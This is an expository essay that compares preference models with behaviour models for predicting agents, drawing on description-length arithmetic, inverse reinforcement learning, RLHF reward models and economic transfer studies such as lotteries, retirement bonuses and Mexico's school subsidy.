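Suppose the reward function takes 20 bits, the planner 5,000, each map 25, each set of corrections 5 and each policy 50. These round numbers are invented but about the right size for the tea-and-coffee grid. A table giving one of five actions for each of 25 cells takes 58 bits, and a map with three barriers and two shops takes about 23. A planner of 5,000 bits is a program of about 625 characters.

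| Contexts | Behaviour model | Preference model | Preference model, planner already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,050 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,320 | 320 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 8,020 | 3,020 |
| 251 | 12,550 | 12,550 | 7,550 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 35,020 | 30,020 |

The preference model needs 5,020 bits for its reward function and planner, but uses 20 fewer bits per context than storing behaviour, so it breaks even after 5,020 / 20 = 251 contexts. If the observer already has a planner, it breaks even after one context. Doubling the length of the reward function would only move the break-even point from 251 contexts to 252.

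If the observer can see each layout, the maps don't need to be stored either. The preference model then uses 45 fewer bits per context than stored behaviour, which offsets its initial overhead after 112 contexts.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold is very sensitive to the saving per context, which is a small difference between larger numbers. If the agent doesn't choose as the planner assumes, corrections soon use up that saving. Correcting one cell takes about 7 bits, to identify the cell and which of the other four actions the agent takes there. With three wrong cells in each layout, the preference model needs about 1,000 contexts to break even. With four, it never does, because the map and corrections together take more bits than the policy.

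Storing behaviour also tends to take fewer bits than inferring a preference when the context is small. At a single fork in the road, the policy "go left" takes 1 bit, and a map of where the two roads lead would almost certainly take more.

So far, the behaviour model has stored every policy from scratch, which is wasteful if the policies are similar. The barrier in front of the tea shop changed only two of the 25 entries in the table, and storing those two changes takes about 13 bits. The preference model can also store only what changed, and adding one barrier to an old map takes about 5 bits. Corrections take another 5, so the preference model uses only about 3 fewer bits than the behaviour model for each new layout of this kind. It needs about 1,700 such layouts to offset the bits required to store the planner.

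In *PRESS*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2014) compressed records of 465,000 journeys by about 15,000 taxis in Singapore, which gives some idea of how this works with real data. Their first step assumes that drivers take the shortest path, so it stores only the points where a driver departs from it. This is in effect a preference model with a list of corrections, and it compressed the routes by a factor of 1.52. The second step gives short codes to short stretches that often appeared in one day's journeys, which is closer to storing behaviour. It compressed the routes by a further factor of 3.05.

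The second step also needed smaller tables, 222 megabytes against 452 for the shortest paths. But it worked on the first step's output, so we can't tell from these figures how well it would have done alone. "Shortest" is also a crude guess at what drivers want, and a better reward function would need fewer corrections. The 452 megabytes hold a planner's results for every pair of road segments, which Song and colleagues stored to save time, so they don't measure the length of the planner itself.

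### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a test of whether something is better described as pursuing a goal at all. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. In their version, a *device* is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something that acts to maximise a reward. The observer gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half:

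$$M_s=\tfrac12 M_d+\tfrac12 M_g,\qquad P(\text{agent}\mid\text{trajectory})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Here $M_d$ is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the devices under consideration, $M_g$ is the same average over all the agents, and $M_s$ combines the two. Each average gives more weight to explanations with higher prior probability, which can depend on how short the explanation is.

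They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 100 trillion possible rules. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons by the quickest route, with occasional errors. The table shows how many bits each explanation needs for the triangle's moves, converted from the natural units in the paper:

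| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is about 10 bits, so the odds are roughly 940 to 1 that it is an agent. For the triangle that runs in circles, the odds are more than 200 million to 1 that it is a device. The triangle that takes a slow route to a balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there.

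In another trajectory, the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then another. Explaining its movement as a device's takes 93 bits, and explaining it as that of an agent with one fixed goal takes 133, so an observer who considered only fixed goals would conclude that the triangle had none. But explaining it as the movement of an agent that can change its goal takes only 44 bits. Orseau and colleagues assign goal changes a probability that falls as the trajectory gets longer, so allowing for them adds few bits if the goal never changes.

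These results depend on the short list of four candidate goals. The list omits "avoid walls", for example, so an observer with a longer list might classify a system as an agent when this one classifies it as a device.

The test compares the lengths of descriptions, and the shorter description needn't resemble what is inside the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can choose good moves without search, so it is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Yet a description of that rule would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

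They also point out that if devices can be any computer program, one of them contains a planner and the agent's goal. The device description of an agent can therefore be longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, which is 5,000 bits in the illustrative calculation. Beyond 251 contexts in that calculation, the shortest program for the agent's behaviour would contain a planner.

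Such a program might be short but take a very long time to run. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a *speed prior*, which makes slow programs less probable. This makes systems count as agents too easily, because the prior penalises a device for the time its internal planner takes to run but doesn't penalise an agent for planning. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for each bit of the agent's goal.

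### Paying for planning

Planning takes time whenever the observer needs a prediction in a new context. In the grid, a planner compares five actions in each of 25 cells and repeats this until the values settle. Ten rounds would take 1,250 comparisons, while reading an action from a stored table takes one step. An observer who expects to see the agent many times in the same layout can therefore save time by planning once and keeping the table, but can't reuse it if every layout is new. Inferring a preference multiplies the planning work, which is one reason Jha and colleagues gave for describing agents with short programs instead.

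For some planning problems, no fast method is known. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision processes around a logic puzzle in which the solver must make a long list of conditions true at once. A small network with a fixed number of layers can compute the rewards and the dynamics, because checking the conditions is easy. Finding the best policy is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a similar gap between rewards and the values of actions, and reports experiments suggesting that this gap is common in ordinary test environments.

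These results support the view that preferences are simpler than behaviour, but only if computing time counts as part of a policy's complexity. A program that tries every possible solution to the puzzle is only a few lines long, so the best policy can be described in few bits, but the program would take too long for the observer to run.

As a compromise, the observer could run the planner in advance on thousands of grid layouts with different values for tea and coffee, then train a neural network to reproduce its answers. The network would take a layout and the two values and return the next step. Prediction then needs no planning, and the preference remains a separate input that the observer can change. The network will make some mistakes, and they are likely to be worse in layouts unlike those it trained on.

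Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried this on a large scale in chess, where the goal is always to win. Their planner was Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. They had it estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

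The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only about 1% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in the network's training data, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. In a tournament between programs, the network had a rating of 2299 and Stockfish 2711. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player that far behind can expect to win about 9% of the points.

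Producing the network also took a lot of computing, since Stockfish's estimates alone would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor. At the same settings, Stockfish could have chosen about 500 million moves in that time, at about 1.5 seconds each. The approach saves computing only if people use the network to choose more moves than that. A change to the rules of chess would require new estimates, while a search program could at least search under the new rules straight away.

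*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains why copying a search is an imperfect way to play without one. It uses a stronger network that had learned to imitate how often a search program examined each move. A move worth examining isn't always the best choice for a player who can't search afterwards. The training games also came from a player with search, and a weaker player without it gets into different positions, so the problem of drifting off the expert's path recurs.

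They therefore trained the network further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play. Miłosz and colleagues also warn against calling such networks grandmasters. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2895 in fast online games against people but 2299 against other programs.

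### When checking is easier than producing

A simpler function usually takes fewer examples to learn, so whichever is simpler to describe, the behaviour or the preference, may also need less data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for language models that learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A developer can use these judgements to adjust the model's policy directly. Or they can train a reward model to predict the judgements, have the language model produce new answers, and train it on the reward model's ratings.

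The second method often works better, which is puzzling because it uses no extra human judgements. The reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues proved that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences, and training finds the best solution in each case, both methods produce the same policy.

In practice, the two methods gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise forum posts. Both used the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. In the first, the model learned directly from the comparisons. In the second, it wrote 25 summaries of each post and was trained on the ones that a reward model rated highest and lowest. GPT-4o judged the results and preferred the second method's summaries. A round of the second method also improved a model that had already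 learned directly from the same comparisons.

They considered five explanations before proposing their own:

| Possible explanation | What Swamy and colleagues found or argued |
|---|---|
| New answers contain new information | The ratings come from a reward model that learned from the same comparisons |
| Direct training strays too far from the starting model | The gap remained when both methods had the same penalty for straying |
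| New answers make training easier | Nearly tripling the amount of data for this stage barely helped |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data | The reward model still helped when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models do better on unfamiliar answers | They did, but they also did better on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The first stage finds a simple reward function, so the second only has to consider policies that score well on some simple reward function, whereas direct training has to search through all policies. In Swamy and colleagues' example of a maze, the learner can judge a route by knowing only that it should reach the goal without going through walls, while a policy has to give the right direction in every cell.

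If this is correct, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so there was hardly any sequence to plan, and the reward model improved the results by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To calculate that score, a reward model would need the person's summary, and a policy that had it could just copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this experiment.

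A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model, which is further evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. But the explanation also requires that simple functions take fewer examples to learn, even in a very large network. Swamy and colleagues cite several possible reasons for this without settling on one.

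*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this account by proving that a language model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce good ones. The supposed need to learn both is one proposed reason why the probabilities a language model gives to its answers, when used as ratings, tend to be less accurate than the ratings of a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues then trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The language model's probabilities picked out the correct route 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, even though the language model couldn't produce a single correct route.

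Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to wording. Ratings based on a language model's probabilities depend more on the exact words, so they do worse when someone paraphrases or translates an answer. This might also explain the ROUGE-L result, since that score measures exact words. It doesn't obviously explain why the advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries, so part of the reason may still be that checking is easier.

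This evidence is indirect for an observer of behaviour, because people who compare two summaries state a preference, while the observer only sees the tea drinker walk to a shop.

### When the preference is the longer description

The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* advises researchers to ask whether the reward or the policy describes the desired behaviour more compactly. It favours the reward for a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, because the same reward works on different terrain. But it warns that inferring rewards often makes a solution more complicated.

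A preference can be more complex than the behaviour it leads to. A commuter might have opinions about hills, noise, scenery and 40 cafés, yet take the same bus every morning. An observer can record the choice of bus in a few bits, while the opinions would take hundreds and wouldn't improve predictions of the commute. The opinions become worth storing only if the observer also has to predict what the commuter will do elsewhere, such as on holiday. Feng and Zhong construct decision processes in which small networks can represent the rewards, the dynamics and the best policy, so the policy isn't much harder to represent than the rewards and dynamics that determine it.

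A preference can also be too simple to help predict behaviour. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes an expert who answers an endless list of questions under a reward function that counts every answer as correct. An imitator who only wants the reward can give any answer. But the expert may choose between answers in a complicated way, and a forecaster would have to learn all of it because the preference doesn't rule out any answer.

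## What happens in experiments when the environment changes?

Even if a preference takes fewer bits to describe than a set of habits, it may not correctly predict what an agent does in a new setting. Researchers can test this directly by fitting both kinds of model in one setting and comparing their predictions in another. Economists have done this with real people, mostly by changing the options on offer. Machine-learning researchers have done it mostly with simulated agents, by changing the environment's layout or dynamics.

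### Choices between lotteries

In a common economics experiment, people say how much certain money they would accept in place of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10. *Expected utility theory* predicts their answers by weighting the utility of each prize by its probability. *Cumulative prospect theory* also allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. For a lottery that pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise, the version that Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested gives the value

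$$w(p)\,v(z_1)+(1-w(p))\,v(z_2),\qquad w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $v(z)$ is $z^{\alpha}$ for gains and $-(-z)^{\beta}$ for losses (this $\beta$ is not a discount factor), and $w$ converts the true probability into the weight people give it. Four numbers therefore describe how a group of people values every lottery of this kind.

Andrews and colleagues compared the two theories against two flexible algorithms. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees, and *kernel regression* predicts an answer from the answers to similar lotteries. Neither algorithm is based on a theory of how people value money. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

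When the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same group, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, with prospect theory's errors on average 6% larger than the random forest's.

They then fitted each model to one group and measured its error on another, which they call its *transfer error*. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also divided this error by the smallest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted to the second group directly:

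$$\text{normalised transfer error}=\frac{\text{error on group }B\text{ after fitting to group }A}{\text{smallest error on }B\text{ after fitting to }B}$$

A score of 1 means the model predicts group B as well as the best model would after seeing B's answers. A score of 3 means its errors are three times as large.

With 44 groups, there are 1,892 ways to choose one for fitting and another for testing. Andrews and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting scores as a *forecast interval* for an unstudied group. They proved that the score for a new group will fall in this interval at least 81% of the time, provided the group comes from the same pool as the old ones. The guarantee is below 90% because the percentiles come from a limited number of groups, which don't include the new one.

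The interval was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest was sometimes as good as prospect theory in a new group, but its failures were much worse.

The algorithms may be flexible enough to learn the quirks of one group, but that may not fully explain the result, because prospect theory is flexible too. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test of how well prospect theory fits randomly invented patterns of answers. It scored 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes, on a scale where 0 means that a theory can fit any pattern and 1 means that it does no better than a crude baseline.

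Thirty of the 44 groups came from a single study in 30 countries, which gave nearly all of them the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only these groups, the theories and the algorithms had indistinguishable forecast intervals for transfer error. The theories predicted better than the algorithms when the lotteries were new, but not when only the people were new.

For example, suppose a person says a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3 to them, and a model trained only on that answer is used to predict how much they would value a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise. An expected utility model uses the answer to estimate how cautious the person is, and predicts a little under $11. A decision tree predicts $3, the only answer in its training data, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

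The real data contain milder versions of this problem. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. After learning from one of these three, the random forest's error on groups it had not learned from was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times after learning from one of the other groups. The gap also narrowed when the models learned from three groups at once.

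This is good evidence that a theory of how people value options helps with new options. It is weaker evidence for lasting preferences, because the study compares different people rather than following the same people across contexts. Also, part of what transfers is the weighting function $w$, which arguably describes a mistake about probabilities rather than something people want.

### A retirement bonus

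Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, used records of 993 male office workers aged 50 or over at a large American firm to follow the same people through a change. In 1982, the firm unexpectedly offered most of its older office workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year, and the departure rate among those eligible roughly doubled. The researchers fitted several models to retirements in 1980, then used them to predict what the 800 men still at the firm would do in 1982.

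The simplest models were regressions that linked the chance of retiring to quantities such as next year's pay and the value of the man's pension. The *option value* model assumes that he compares retiring now with retiring at the best later age. It estimates how heavily he discounts the future, and how much more a dollar is worth to him when he doesn't have to work for it. A *dynamic programming* model makes the same comparison but also takes into account that he can reconsider every year. The table gives a measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual departures at each age, so lower is better:

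| Model | 1980 (used for fitting) | 1982 (with the bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression that fitted 1980 best | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Regression that predicted 1982 best | 38.2 | 57.3 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming | 41.5 | 24.3 |

On this measure, the model that fit 1980 best was a poor one for 1982. Another measure, the likelihood, already slightly favoured dynamic programming in 1980, so an observer's choice of model would have depended on how they measured fit.

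A preference model with the right form can still predict poorly if its parameter values are wrong. One regression used each man's option value, but calculated it from assumed preferences instead of estimated ones. Its mismatch in 1982 was 180, worse than that of most regressions that used only pay and benefits.

The option value model, one of the preference models, also greatly underestimated how likely men still at the firm at 65 were to leave at that age. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute this to an effect of turning 65 that is unrelated to earnings or benefits. The men seem to have been following a custom more than calculating their best option, and a behaviour model could easily record that pattern.

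### Paying families to send children to school

In 1997, Mexico began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. To evaluate the programme, officials randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the payments or serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model of parents' decisions to data from families who had not been paid, predicted the effect of the payments, and compared the prediction with the trial's results.

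None of these families had experience of a school subsidy, but they faced different wages for their children. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, show why that helps, using a simplified family budget:

$$c=n+e(1-y)+gy=(n+g)+(e-g)(1-y)$$

Here $c$ is what the family can spend, $n$ is its other income, $e$ is what the child could earn, and $g$ is the grant. The number $y$ is 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if the child works. The right-hand side is the budget of a family without a grant whose other income is higher by $g$ and whose child could earn $g$ less. An economist who has seen how families respond to different incomes and wages can therefore predict their response to a grant that has never existed. This is the same argument as Heckman's about tuition and earnings, and it again requires a theory of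 the decision.

Todd and Wolpin's full model also covers decisions about having more children. It predicted the attendance rates of boys and girls aged 12 to 15 in the paid villages to within one percentage point. It estimated that the payments raised girls' attendance in those villages by 10.1 percentage points, while the trial's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the method of comparison.

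The model predicted about as large an effect for boys as for girls, but the trial found a smaller effect for boys, which was usually not statistically significant. The model had also slightly underpredicted attendance without the payments, so its accurate figure for boys' attendance was probably partly due to two errors cancelling out. It did worst with children who were behind at school and had finished sixth grade, overpredicting attendance by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys.

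This was a demanding test, because the model had to predict the response to a new kind of payment. But the test didn't compare it with a more flexible model, so it can't show that a preference model predicts better than the alternatives. In an earlier comparison that Todd and Wolpin mention, Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast the later careers of young American men. Their preference model predicted white-collar work better than a purely statistical model did, but blue-collar work worse. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), the published version of the Mexican study, also uses the model to evaluate alternative policies that no trial had tested.

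Gechter and colleagues compared rival methods for advising a hypothetical planner in Morocco who must decide which children to offer payments. The planner has the Mexican trial's results and data on Moroccan families without payments. The researchers scored each method's advice against a randomised trial in Morocco, counting a payment as worthwhile only if it raised enrolment enough to justify its cost.

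| Method | Its advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average Mexican effects by age and sex | Pay for 13% of children | Joint best |
| Random forest fitted to Mexican children | Pay for more children | Significantly worse than the averages |
| Preference model with a flexible response to wages and income, fitted to Moroccan families | Exaggerated the payments' effects | Only slightly better than paying for everyone |
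| Preference model with fixed formulas, fitted to Moroccan families | Pay for almost nobody | Joint best |

The random forest used details such as literacy and whether the child's father was alive. Gechter and colleagues suspect that some of the patterns it found were specific to the Mexican programme, a problem they call "contextual overfitting". The flexible preference model had a similar problem within Morocco, because its estimates were too volatile.

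The results only partly support the claim Liang cites this study for, that preference models give better policy advice in new places than flexible algorithms do. Only one of the two preference models did well, and a table of averages with no theory of how families behave did equally well. The successful preference model recommended payments for almost no children, which happened to be close to the best policy in Morocco because the payments were barely worth their cost for any child. The study also didn't test whether preferences estimated in Mexico carry over to Morocco, since the researchers fitted both preference models to Moroccan families. Gechter and colleagues describe the results, which cover only one pair of countries, as preliminary.

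### Retraining agents on a learned reward

Machine-learning researchers usually test transfer differently. They infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour, discard the policy, change the environment and train a new agent on the inferred rewards. This is a hard test because training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, even if an error in the inferred rewards is what makes it score highly.

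The discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning is no use for this, since its score becomes the same everywhere as the imitation improves. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned it so that a reward function would remain at the end. In their method, *adversarial IRL*, the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

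$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the imitator's policy, $g$ is the estimated reward and $h$ is a potential-shaping term. Two neural networks learn $g$ and $h$.

When the imitator matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is 50% for every input. This requires $\exp f=\pi$, so $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This is the reward function that only stores a policy, and an agent trained on it would repeat the expert's old behaviour under any dynamics. Adversarial IRL therefore keeps only $g$ and discards the shaping term.

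At the original fork, the agent goes left to L 73% of the time and right to R 27%, so $f$ is −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. The terms $g$ and $h$ for the fork itself are the same for both turns, so the difference of 1 must come from $0.9\,h(L)-0.9\,h(R)$, which makes $h(L)$ 1.11 larger than $h(R)$. The agent has only one way to leave L or R, so $f$ is zero there, and $g(L)$ must also be 1.11 larger than $g(R)$. The method correctly finds how much more an agent would have to like L than R, assuming that the agent cares about places and not about turns.

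The separation works only if the dynamics satisfy a condition called *decomposability*. Roughly, if each transition has a value that is the sum of one number for the present state and another for the next, an observer who sees only these sums must be able to work out both numbers, apart from a constant.

This condition fails on a chessboard where the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move changes the colour of the square it is on, so it would collect a bonus for white squares every other step whatever it did, and we can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants the bonus. If the rules change so that it can stand still, an agent trained with a false bonus for white may stop on a white square and stay there.

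Fu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, including in a maze with a changed layout and on a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. They report that it greatly outperformed earlier methods when the dynamics changed. The tests suited a reward function, because the reward for moving forward still applies after the robot's legs are disabled, even though its old way of walking is of little use.

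Other researchers soon extended the idea. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next, as the shaping term, and its reward can depend on actions as well as states. *oIRL* (2020) splits the task into several skills and learns rewards along with a policy for choosing between them. Both methods are meant to produce rewards that transfer, and *oIRL* reports success in complex transfer tasks. But it also describes the rewards that IRL learns as generally "heavily entangled with the dynamics", although adversarial IRL had been designed to separate the two more than two years earlier.

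Later attempts to use adversarial IRL were less successful. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) lists three studies between 2020 and 2022 in which the method's rewards transferred poorly. Critics blamed either the decomposability condition, which they considered unrealistic, or gaps in the proof that the method finds the right reward.

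Zhang and colleagues defend the method and blame the training. They argue that a reward that depends only on the state transfers if

$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=n-1$$

where $P$ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $n$ is the number of states. An observer usually doesn't know $P$, so they treat it as random and ask how often the condition holds. Using *random matrix theory*, which describes the typical properties of large tables of random numbers, they show that it almost always holds when there are many states, and by a comfortable margin.

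They therefore attribute poor transfer to unstable reinforcement learning, and address it by using different algorithms before and after the change. While learning the reward, the imitator trains only on fresh experience from its current policy, which is more stable. In the new environment, the agent also reuses old experience, which is more efficient. They report significantly better transfer with this combination.

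The remedy may well help, but the theory only weakly supports it. In the basic random model, any state can lead directly to any other, while an agent in a maze can move directly only to neighbouring cells. The analysis also covers cases where the observer knows the positions of some obstacles. The chessboard also seems to be a counterexample to the condition itself, because it can pass the rank test even though behaviour there doesn't reveal whether the agent likes white squares.

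### Starting points, layouts, dynamics and options

Moving an agent to a new starting point in a familiar environment provides little evidence about preferences. In the motion-capture experiment, one method beat behaviour cloning from new starting poses, although neither method had a reward function. Google's rewards worked well for new pairs of starting points and destinations, but nobody compared them with behaviour cloning.

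The evidence on new layouts is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from small grids with simulated agents. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, the network that predicted actions best had learned almost nothing useful about the rewards. ROTE's short programs also beat inverse planning after a move to a different grid, though the agents in that test were themselves short programs. Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new layout may therefore not require the reward function, although helping the agent does. Prediction without it could work less well on real roads. Tran and colleagues warn that a network can predict each turn accurately and still produce a route that never reaches the destination, or send drivers to the wrong alternatives when a road closes.

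When the dynamics change, inferred rewards have an advantage if the observer has seen the agent under several dynamics. The comparison by Villin and colleagues is the clearest case, but it used randomly generated environments and simulated agents that had fixed rewards. The adversarial IRL tests also used simulated experts with known rewards. These experiments can show that a method recovers lasting preferences in agents that have them, but they can't show that people have such preferences.

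New options are the best case for preference models, and the only one with substantial evidence from real people. A pension bonus, a school grant or an unfamiliar lottery changes what each choice is worth. A model of how people value money can take the new amount as an input, which a model based only on counts of past choices cannot do.

However, the flexible models that did worse in these comparisons were small and narrowly trained. The random forest in the lottery study usually learned from a single group of participants, and training it on three groups reduced its disadvantage. Centaur, which had much broader training, still predicted well when an option was added. A fair test would give a model like Centaur the 1980 retirement records and a description of the bonus, then have it predict who would leave in 1982.

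## Do people and AI systems have preferences that persist?

Anyone who uses retirements in 1980 to predict who will take a bonus in 1982 assumes that people want the same things in both years. If their wants change with the context, even an accurate model of their preferences in 1980 won't help predict their choices in 1982. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people's preferences are this stable, and researchers now have similar doubts about language models.

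### Choosing and pricing

Suppose someone can choose between a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30, which both pay $9 on average. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that, in pairs like this, many people choose the bet with the better odds but ask for more money to give up the one with the larger prize. Someone might choose the first bet, then ask $8 for it and $11 for the second. No single ranking of the bets fits both answers. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*, and a common explanation is that people pay more attention to the prizes when naming a price and to the odds when choosing.

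One conclusion is that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one to suit the question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this view to AI systems. It argues that people's preferences form partly through using a system, so a system that satisfies those preferences may simply have shaped them.

Defenders of stable preferences reply that reversals tend to become rarer when people repeat the task for real money and lose money when they are inconsistent. This suggests that people have tastes but need practice to apply them. Stable tastes combined with limited attention could also explain the reversals. If people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting too little for the odds, they will overprice the long shot even though their attitude to money and risk hasn't changed.

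*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a general version of this idea, *resource rationality*, which explains many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and thought. An observer who accepts it would give more weight to decisions people made after thinking longer. This amounts to treating one of the two answers as a mistake, and it is hard to tell mistakes from preferences.

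Wording can matter even when the type of question stays the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. In its small survey, participants rated two pairs of prompts that had the same meaning within each pair but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, though the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Only about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more, so a few very large changes probably account for much of the average shift. Two pairs are also too few to show how common the problem is.

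### Roles, norms and reasons

Beyond reversals, Tan and colleagues' main objection to preference models is that a preference ranks one option above another without recording why. They argue that people work out their preferences from their values, roles and the norms around them, and that an observer who doesn't know these reasons can't tell how someone will judge an unfamiliar option.

Suppose the tea drinker has coffee at work because her colleagues all go for coffee together. An observer who sees her only at work will conclude that she prefers coffee, and will be wrong about what she drinks at home. Or suppose she walks past the tea shop because she has promised to meet a friend. A reward function that depends only on the present state and action can't represent the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes the promise.

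Sometimes people have no preference between two options. Tan and colleagues give the example of choosing between risking severe poverty in a democratic country and living securely in one without political freedom. Someone who can't say which is better may not be indifferent, because a small bonus added to either option would settle the choice for an indifferent person. A reward function gives each option a number, so it must rate the options as equal or rank one above the other.

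Tan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as taste, health and company. They then weigh these evaluations against each other, in a way that depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose. In this model, someone could keep the same values for years while their preferences changed from one context to the next.

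Values can change too. People adapt their values to what is available, or take up an art form to learn to appreciate it. An observer can model some changes as a person gradually discovering a fixed preference, but Tan and colleagues argue that this doesn't account for a real change in values.

Tan and colleagues accept reward functions in some contexts. People buying groceries or planning a journey usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a reward function can represent those trade-offs well. But Tan and colleagues expect it to fail when an observer applies it outside that context.

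### Making context an input

A defender of preference models can reply that the reward function should take the context as an input. The observer then infers $R(s,c)$, where $c$ is the context, instead of $R(s)$. If the agent prefers tea at home and coffee at work, four numbers, one for each drink in each place, describe its preferences in every layout of both places. This model is still compact, and it can predict what the agent will do when someone moves the shops.

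An observer who models behaviour context by context has to decide what counts as a context. An agent's choice might depend on the weather, the day of the week and who else is there. If the observer adds enough of these details, every recorded choice has its own context. The observer can then explain each choice by giving the highest reward to whatever the agent did, and the reward function becomes a table of past behaviour. Tan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else fits perfectly, but it predicts nothing about the person's next trip to the shop.

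Letting the reward vary with context also removes the test for a lasting preference, which is whether a single reward function fits an agent's policies in two different layouts. A single function usually can't fit both policies unless the same preference produced both. If each layout can have its own reward function, any two policies will fit.

Preferences that change between contexts can also remove the preference model's saving in storage. In the illustrative grid calculation, a new reward function for every layout would take 20 bits, exactly the amount the model saves per layout, so it would never make up for the bits needed to store its planner.

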